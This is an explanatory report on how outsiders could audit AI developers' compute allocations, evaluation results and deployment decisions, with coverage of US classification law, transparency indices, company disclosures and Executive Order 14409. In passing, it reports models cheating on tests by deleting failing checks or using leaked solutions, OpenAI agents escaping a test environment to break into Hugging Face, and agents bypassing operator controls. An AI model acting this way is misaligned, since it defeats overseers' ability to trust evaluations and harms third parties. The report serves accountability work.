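# How secret AI compute allocations, evaluation results and deployment decisions can be audited

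## What is being kept secret, and what would an auditor need to see?

A few companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Those companies, and the governments that deal with them, hold most of the records that would explain how they handle the models. This report covers three kinds of records. Records of compute allocations show how an organisation divides its computing power (compute) among uses such as training, safety research and serving customers. Evaluation results show what a model could do, or how it behaved, in a structured test. Records of deployment decisions show who chose to release, restrict or withdraw a model, or to keep it for internal use, and why.

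Developers and agencies often base public claims on these records. A developer may announce that its new model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, or that it uses a fixed share of its chips for safety. An agency may announce that it looked at a model and had no objection. Outsiders who cannot see the records have to trust these statements unless someone independent can check the records for them.

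### Who holds the records

A developer's compute records include job scheduler logs, which show which team ran what, on how many chips and for how long. They also include cloud invoices, chip orders and the internal budgets that set each team's share in advance. A cloud company that rents out the chips has its own records, which usually contain good figures on usage but little about what the chips were used for. Governments keep similar records for machines they own or rent. An audit would check whether the computing power went where the organisation said it went. If a company promised a tenth of its chips to safety research, for example, the auditor would add up the chip-hours used for that research and compare them with the total. The main difficulty would be deciding which jobs count as safety research.

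Evaluation results are more scattered, held by developers, the outside testers they hire, and public bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. The full record includes the test questions and settings, the transcripts of the model's answers, the scores and the final report. An auditor would need to establish whether the model can do what is reported, and whether it can do more. Earlier agreements gave CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, went further and called for classified benchmarks.

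The records of a deployment decision include risk assessments, committee minutes, sign-off memos, the written policy that the decision-makers were meant to follow, and letters between companies and agencies. An auditor would check whether the decision-makers saw the evidence and followed their own rules. These records are more likely to have gaps than records of chip use and test answers, because computers log those automatically, while someone has to write down what happens in a meeting.

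### What an audit checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The paper distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true (a figure for training compute, say), from evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or an organisation. In this report, an audit always means an examination by someone independent of the audited body, who checks its claims against the underlying records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for the US Congress, takes independence to mean that nobody on the audit has a personal interest in the outcome.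 Its staff attest to this every two weeks, according to GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards*.

Retesting a model can therefore show an auditor what the model does now, but not whether an earlier evaluation report was honest or whether anyone read it.

A typical release announcement includes a sentence like "We tested the model for hacking ability, it scored below our limit, and we released it." That sentence contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

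One claim an auditor would need to check is that the company ran the test. Time-stamped logs that name the exact model version would support this claim, provided nobody altered them afterwards. A cryptographic signature, a code that stops matching if anyone changes the file, would help to show that nobody had. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance methods for AI models in use, found that Amazon, Google and OpenAI did not sign the results their evaluation services produced. OpenAI had scheduled its service to close on 30 November 2026. The survey lists signed results as a topic for further research, so for now outsiders mostly have to trust the company's statement that it ran the test.

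It is harder to check whether the reported result is accurate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a dishonest developer. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and asked an automated auditor to judge whether each reported response was the model's real response to a query or its response to some other input. Whether the auditor could tell the difference depended on its access to the model's internal layers. A frontier model might behave differently from these tiny ones, but the experiment suggests that an auditor who sees only reported outputs would struggle to detect a substituted response.

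The last claim is that somebody acted on the result. A genuine score may not have affected any decision, so the auditor needs to see a limit written down before the test and a dated decision that refers to the score. If the developer chose the limit after seeing the score, the comparison is worthless. Published reports seldom settle any of this. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

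### An invented example: 40% of a set of hacking tasks

Suppose a developer tests its new model on 50 hacking tasks, reports that the model solved 20 of them (40%), and releases it because the developer considers 40% acceptably low. What would an auditor need before that 40% could support the decision?

An auditor first needs to see the tasks, because a score of 40% on fifty classroom exercises means something very different from 40% on fifty break-ins to well-defended networks. The auditor also needs the transcripts, because models cheat, which raises their scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the European Union and the United States, gives examples of models looking up the answers online, deleting the checks they are failing, and finding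 a solution file left in the test environment. Fifty tasks are also too few for a precise score. If they are a random sample of the hacking problems the developer cares about, the usual 95% margin around a score of 40% runs from a little over a quarter to a little over a half.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose the model had five tries at each task and needed to succeed only once. If the tries are independent and every task is equally hard, a success rate of *p* on a single try becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ over five, so a reported 40% means a single-try rate of only about 10%. If instead the model always solves the same 20 tasks and never solves the other 30, its single-try rate is also 40%. The reported figure is consistent with either case or anything between them. Conversely, a 40% single-try rate could mean a success rate as high as 92% for an attacker who tries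 five times.

The auditor needs to know what tools the model had, such as a command line, internet access or ready-made scanning software. Without them, a model may fail tasks that it would solve for any competent user who supplied them. The auditor also needs to know how the testers prepared, because they often adjust their instructions to get the best out of a model. The International Network advises them to do this on a separate set of tasks from the one they report, and to record the settings they discarded.

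Safeguards can badly distort an evaluation score. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and an automatic grader will probably count a refusal as a failure. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 tasks, a score of 40%, but 15 of its 30 failures were refusals. It then solved 20 of the 35 tasks it attempted, or 57%. Someone who gets around the refusals will have a model whose success rate is closer to 57%.

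Compute per attempt may be the easiest item to overlook in a test report. Researchers led from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave ten models up to 50 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt at 71 hacking challenges. All ten were still improving at the largest budget, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). On that evidence, a model's score at a small budget is a lower bound on what the model can do.

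The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, but barely improved with a much larger token budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Cybench scores did rise with spending, though unevenly, while on a test of defensive security work the most expensive runs did not necessarily perform best. Nobody can tell in advance whether a larger budget would raise the invented model's scores. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, and an auditor should ask for those results.

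Finally, the auditor needs the threshold for concern. If the developer's policy was to hold back any model that scored 50%, then a score of 40% on 50 tasks doesn't clearly pass, because the margin of error extends above 50%. The threshold must also be set for the same conditions as the test. A threshold meant for five attempts with safeguards off can't usefully be compared with a score from one attempt with safeguards on. The version of the model that went on sale should also be the one that was tested, which is one reason the International Network tells evaluators to record the version, the code and every setting.

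### The grounds for withholding

Any of these items may be missing from the auditor's file, and the legal reason can differ from one to the next.

If a government agency wrote the hacking tasks, it may have classified them under *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order is still in force. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that supervises classification, cited it as the governing text in August 2026, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Only certain people may classify information: the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials who hold a written delegation. The government must own, produce or control the information, or have had someone produce it on its behalf, so a developer's purely private test results fall outside the order.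 The information must also concern a subject listed in the order, such as "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" relating to national security, which fits hacking tests well.

The official must be able to identify or describe the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, and the harm fixes the level:

| Level | Expected harm to national security |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage |
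| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something new that meets the same standard. A table of government chip purchases might qualify even if each line is harmless on its own.

Under the order, nobody may use classification to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Critics of a secret AI review would most like to invoke this rule, but it is hard to use because it depends on motive, and the best evidence of motive is often inside the secret file. Under another clause, officials must not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, but that clause creates no right that a court could enforce. Most classification is routine copying. People who summarise or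 repeat classified material carry its markings forward and need no special authority to do so. In 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), a post on the Knight First Amendment Institute's blog.

People with authorised access can challenge a classification internally. Members of the public can request a mandatory declassification review, except for material from the sitting president's White House staff or information already in litigation. Both groups can appeal to an interagency panel that only the president can overrule. The panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. A requester can also sue under the Freedom of Information Act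 (FOIA), which protects classified records only if they are "in fact properly classified" (quoted in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Exemption 1*).

Restricted Data is a separate category, governed by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. A test of whether a model can help to design a nuclear bomb could generate answers that fall into this category. Information that private persons generated without a government contract can also be Restricted Data. Under the federal rules on the *Management of Restricted Data*, the secretary or deputy secretary of energy decides in writing whether it is. Anyone may propose declassification to the Department of Energy, and department officials make the final ruling on formal challenges.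 The test under 42 U.S.C. § 2162 is whether the information can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Most AI records should fall outside the category, since the department's regulations presume that mathematics and engineering are generally unclassified.

Executive Order 13556 created a milder label, controlled unclassified information, in 2010. Agencies put it on unclassified material that they must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, such as a company's confidential data in a government file. Someone with authorised access who thinks the label is wrong can challenge it with the agency. The label does not by itself exempt a record from FOIA, so to withhold a record from outsiders the agency has to find an exemption that applies.

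In the invented example, compute per attempt and the details of the model would probably be trade secrets. Under US federal law, a trade secret is business or technical information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to disclose a trade secret under a protective order that limits who sees it, and a regulator may have a statutory power to demand it. An auditor without a court order or such a power has to negotiate for access, and usually signs a nondisclosure agreement, which restricts what they may repeat.

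Companies can tightly restrict outside investigators. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven pre-agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and worked under terms that let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report.

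The White House could claim executive privilege over advice to the president about whether a model should go on sale. Presidents use the privilege to resist demands from Congress and the courts for confidential communications with their advisers, and agencies claim a related protection for their internal deliberations. Neither requires that the material be classified or that its release would harm national security. The challenger has to show a need for the document that outweighs the interest in candid advice. The Supreme Court weighed those interests in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), recognising the privilege but ordering the president to hand over tapes for a criminal trial. Congress can issue a subpoena, but it usually bargains with the White House over what it gets to see.

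## What do outsiders know about who gets computing power and how it is used?

Governments disclose the most about the computers they let scientists use. Anyone can look up which researchers won time on the US Energy Department's largest open-science supercomputers, for which projects, and how much they got. Outsiders can learn much less about the computers that run classified work, or about what AI developers do with their chips.

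### Public research computers

The Energy Department allocates most of the computing time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, through two competitions. The larger one, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), awards up to 60% of the time and is open to researchers from any country. Outside scientists judge the proposals, and laboratory staff check that the software can use the machine well. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) awards up to 30% and favours work that serves the department's missions, such as energy research. The laboratories allocate the rest at their discretion.

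For each INCITE award, the organisers publish the lead researcher, the institution, a project summary, the machine and the number of node-hours. A node-hour is one hour on a node, which is one of the thousands of linked computers that make up a supercomputer. The amount of computing in a node-hour differs between machines, because a Frontier node has four graphics processors and an Aurora node has six of another make. Anyone adding up awards across the two would have to convert them first.

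The lists show how much computing time researchers won, which may differ from how much they used. A project can leave hours unused because its software wasn't ready, and an auditor would need the scheduler logs to find out. Reviewers' scores and rejected proposals stay confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the competition was fair.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) serves researchers and teachers who can't easily get AI chips. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and has published a list of projects, along with the institutions and the resources they received. Part of the computing comes from companies, which makes it harder to measure. For example, Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and the number of chip-hours those credits buy depends on Microsoft's prices.

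In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, the newest and least settled of the programmes. It links the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform. The order calls for an annual report to the president on the platform and its users, but not a public one. Companies will pay for some of the new machines and share the computing power with the department, under deals like the one with the chipmaker AMD that Reuters reported in October 2025. A full account of those machines would have to include how many hours the companies used and which scientists got the rest.

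GAO reviewed the government's national strategy for high-performance computing in 2021 and called for better reporting and a more detailed plan. Because GAO examined policy across agencies, its review is weak evidence about whether any particular award of computer time went where the records indicate.

### Classified machines

The Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories design and maintain US nuclear weapons. They are quite open about their computing hardware. In November 2024, Livermore announced that El Capitan had become the fastest supercomputer on the public rankings, at about 1.7 billion billion calculations a second, and named its chips and manufacturer. Livermore built El Capitan mainly for classified simulations of nuclear weapons, for which it publishes nothing like INCITE's list of projects and hours.

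Commercial AI models run on these systems too. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that the laboratory later moved to a classified network. The public knows which company supplied the model and which machine received it, but not how much of the machine it uses or for which tasks.

Defence agencies mostly publish dollar figures. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Outsiders can't learn much about compute from a contract ceiling, because the money can also pay for staff, software and training, and the agency may never spend all of it. The government publishes budget totals for the intelligence agencies without a breakdown by programme, so outsiders can't even work out a ceiling for those agencies' spending on AI chips.

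### How developers divide their compute

An AI developer can run training, research and customer service on many of the same chips, so it can move compute from one use to another without building anything an outsider could see.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to slow AI development. Larsen and Dean divide compute into the categories they think matter most: serving customers, running classifiers that detect misuse, research that makes models more capable, other research (which includes much safety work), and idle chips. In their hypothetical example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to customers and 4% to other research.

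Capabilities research covers several activities that outsiders would want to tell apart. A company runs many smaller experiments to learn how to train its next model better, then does a final training run to produce the model it releases. It also uses finished models internally to write code, generate data and carry out research. A company could go months without starting a large training run and still make progress through experiments and internal use.

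Sorting the jobs is difficult. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and much of the compute is used to run the model rather than update it. A log that only distinguished "training" from "running" could make this look like ordinary use. Some customer conversations are also used for training. And a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more capable, so a company could label the work as safety research. Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. That rule makes the safety figure harder to inflate, but someone still has to judge each borderline job.

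Under one proposal, companies would log every job with its user, chip type and chip-hours, convert the hours into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories, and publish each category's share for an independent auditor to verify. The auditor would also need to know that the log covered every chip, which is the problem compute accounting is meant to solve.

### What developers publish

In the broadest survey of company disclosure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources used to build a flagship model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information with help from AI agents and checked it by hand.

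The average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects. Nine indicators dealt with compute, including the amount used for the final training run, the total including experiments, the hardware and the energy. One covered how the company divides compute across the teams that build and release the model.

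The score fell from 58 to 40, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 they had scored only companies that submitted reports. Still, some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10²³ operations, but it gave no such figure in 2025. Several companies that appeared in both years also lost many points, including Meta (29) and OpenAI (14), though the new indicators may account for part of their losses.

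A high score wouldn't prove that a company's figures were right, either. The index measures whether a developer disclosed something, and the researchers had no access to scheduler logs to check the disclosures against.

A newer scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded nine companies on 37 safety indicators in July. None of them measures how a company divides its compute, so a developer could earn a good grade for its safety research without disclosing what share of its chips went to that research.

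The US government briefly asked for some of this information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total power if the cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second and met other conditions. Such a cluster would take 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the 10²⁶ threshold for models at full speed, and about a month at a more realistic 40%.

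These reports would have gone to the government, not the public, and the order didn't require them to show how much computing power went to safety research, experiments and customers. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reporting in September 2024 but hadn't finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to a new "superalignment" team over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. This is probably the best-known promise that any developer has made about a compute allocation.

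That wording could mean very different amounts of computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, a generous reading would give the team 20,000 chips for all four years, or 80,000 chip-years. A narrower reading would give it a fifth of one year's output from the 100,000 chips, or 20,000 chip-years, spread over the four years. Either way the amount is fixed, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI added chips. If OpenAI's fleet grew tenfold, 20,000 chips would be 2% of it.

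The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly rejected the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing 20%. Some of them said that nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20%.

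These accounts are consistent, and one came from Leike, who had run the team. But no outsider saw how many chip-hours the team received, and OpenAI had published neither a starting total nor a schedule. An auditor would have had to decide what the promise meant before checking whether OpenAI kept it.

### Estimates and securities filings

When developers don't disclose how much compute a training run used, researchers estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, does this in two main ways. If the developer has published the size of the model and its training data, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta said it trained its Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Meta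 reported.

Outsiders have to estimate a closed model's training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed achieved. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 30% of top speed, and about 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 50%. The number of chips and the length of the run are often guesses too, so the real uncertainty is wider than this range.

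Neither method shows how a company divides its chips between uses, so Epoch has turned to financial reporting. It estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users. It also estimated that most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released ones. If other developers are similar, an outsider who looked only at final training runs would miss most research compute.

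Securities disclosure rules have since led to better figures for one company, Anthropic, which filed a prospectus, known as an S-1, in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. The table combines Anthropic's figures with Tom's Hardware's estimates.

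| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

By these numbers, training, research and internal use grew from about half of compute spending to about two-thirds. A company faces legal liability for false statements in a prospectus, so the underlying figures are more credible than figures in a blog post.

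The last row does not separate the uses that matter most for safety. It combines final training runs, experiments, safety research and the staff's own use of Claude, so it would be the same whether safety research took 1% of that compute or 30%. Anthropic told investors that it manages compute as a single resource shared by all workloads. It did not disclose how it decides the split, or what percentage of its capacity each kind of chip provides.

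Shares of spending also differ from shares of chip-hours. Anthropic said compute bought at short notice usually costs more per unit. If serving customers took 27% of spending but ran entirely on chips that cost twice as much per hour as the rest, it would account for only about 16% of chip-hours.

Anthropic also withheld the total of its spending commitments for future compute from the October version of the filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, while Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, from a confidential draft. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because MarketWatch included spending that might never happen. Companies normally supply withheld figures before they sell the shares, but the total would show only how much compute Anthropic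 had ordered, not how it would use it.

One outside group, METR, has seen more. The nonprofit, which evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave it data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported.

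That finding about compute comes from someone other than the developer. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help rival developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which depended on redacted material. Readers can't redo the analysis, so they have to rely on METR's judgement and independence.

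### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. CyberScoop reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

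An outsider can confirm that Anthropic made the announcement and had told investors something similar earlier. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic had mentioned in its October prospectus a recent decision to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Anthropic made that earlier statement under securities law and listed the delay among the risks to its business, so it probably did postpone something.

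Outsiders can't confirm the dates. Anthropic hadn't published the original November schedule, and outsiders might not notice when the run began. They also couldn't tell a delay for safety from one caused by late chips or a failed experiment. Nothing public suggests that either happened here, but only internal records could rule them out. The best evidence would be a training plan dated before the decision, the decision memo, and job logs from all of Anthropic's clusters showing that no large pretraining run began in the meantime.

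The logs would also show what the chips did instead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research went on during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had told investors that customers wanted more compute than it could supply, so the chips probably didn't sit idle. The delay slowed the company's progress more if the chips served customers or ran safety research than if they ran experiments for the next model.

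Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research and development continued. Lifland thought the model behind that figure somewhat underestimated the effect. The estimate is a forecast and could be too high or too low, depending on how compute was actually allocated during those six weeks.

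Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. To check this, an auditor would need an internal record of every job that used the new model in those two weeks, and would have to decide which ones counted as safety work. Lifland considered this promise more significant than the training delay, if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research.

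Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access meant to resemble an employee's. They might be able to check both promises, but they would need the job logs, the training plan and permission to publish what they found. The commentator thezvi argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies were giving evaluators less than the full access promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

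## How did US government test results become secret?

Until June 2026, the US government published some of its tests of AI models. Most of that work came from CAISI, a small civilian office that could share findings with the public and other researchers. By August, White House officials had told CAISI to stop, and a few companies had seen a new review framework that was not public.

### CAISI's tests before the halt

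CAISI started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It has tested OpenAI and Anthropic models since 2024 under voluntary agreements with the companies. It published some assessments of named models, including a September 2025 comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It also wrote about testing methods, for instance in posts on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* about competitions to break the security of AI models and about how models cheat in tests.

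On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not disclose how many of these evaluations had led to a public report. Outsiders had seen only some of the results, so they couldn't tell whether those were typical. An auditor would want a list of all the evaluations, with the model version, the date, and the reason for withholding each unpublished report.

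Some results would probably never have been published. Developers often gave CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, which improves the measurement, but a detailed report on such a test could show attackers what to expect if they got past the safeguards. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies could take part, so the record of a test may be classified even though the model is a commercial product.

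### The halt in June

The White House had begun to take closer control of CAISI that spring. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took the details of the three new agreements off its website without explanation.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The story, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said CAISI was still testing models for the government and that the White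 House had ordered the removal of the May announcement.

Later events support the Journal's account. The order's last deadline passed on 1 August, and CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Members of Congress had asked in August why the reports had stopped. By November the office also had no permanent leader and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move there.

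The office still issues general guidance. In October it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents bypass their operators' controls, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported. The halt seems to apply mainly to CAISI's model test results.

The Journal reported no legal ground for the halt, and officials may not have needed one. Congress had not written CAISI's responsibilities into law, so the office probably had no statutory duty to publish. An unclassified assessment remains unclassified if officials hold it back, and anyone could request it under FOIA.

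### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review system. They had to consult the Commerce Department, whose staff had done the testing until then, but Commerce did not get a leading role.

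**Clause (a)** requires the departments to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for measuring advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. It is not entirely clear whether the determination means setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, reads it as a power to designate individual models.

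Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company can't insist on seeing its own model's assessment. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would fall below the threshold.

**Clause (b)** calls for the departments to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under (b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. Tillipman points out that the order doesn't require the NSA director to wait for such a request.

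Under (b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90. The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. Suppose a developer wants to give the model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Government access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a three-day review would fit the wording.

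The same clause requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These protect the developer, whose model would be extremely valuable to a thief or competitor. Depending on how the parties write them, the terms could also stop the government from publishing its findings, even unclassified ones.

Under (b)(iii), the developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners. These partners get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. Early access could also give a partner a commercial advantage. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and doesn't require anyone to publish their names.

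Under **clause (c)**, section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a developer can decline the review without breaking the order. But the clause limits only section 3, and the government can put pressure on companies in other ways. Tillipman argues that federal buyers could make participation a condition of a contract or score participants' bids higher. A company that lost a contract this way could challenge the visible terms of the bidding, but might never see the classified benchmark behind them. Tillipman made this prediction in June, before the framework existed, though federal cloud security standards did go from guidance to requirement in much the same way.

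Section 3 doesn't require anyone to publish a result, report it to Congress or confirm that a review took place. The word "classified" appears once in the section, where it describes the benchmarking process in clause (a). The order never describes the voluntary framework in clause (b) as classified.

To classify the framework, an official would have to meet the tests in Executive Order 13526. Officials may have classified particular passages, such as any that reveal the threshold. But on 3 August a White House official defended keeping the framework private without claiming that it was classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

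### The framework that officials completed in August

The same official said the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that White House staff went through the framework on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini described the text as a draft and could not establish whether it was final.

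Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from two reports, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The table compares them with the published order.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Press reports about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Models above a threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
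| Open models | No mention | Excluded |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days, with a version close to launch |
| Security | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Who reviews | The NSA director decides what is covered; other roles unspecified | Officials from several offices |
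| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | No names; unclear whether foreign governments qualify |

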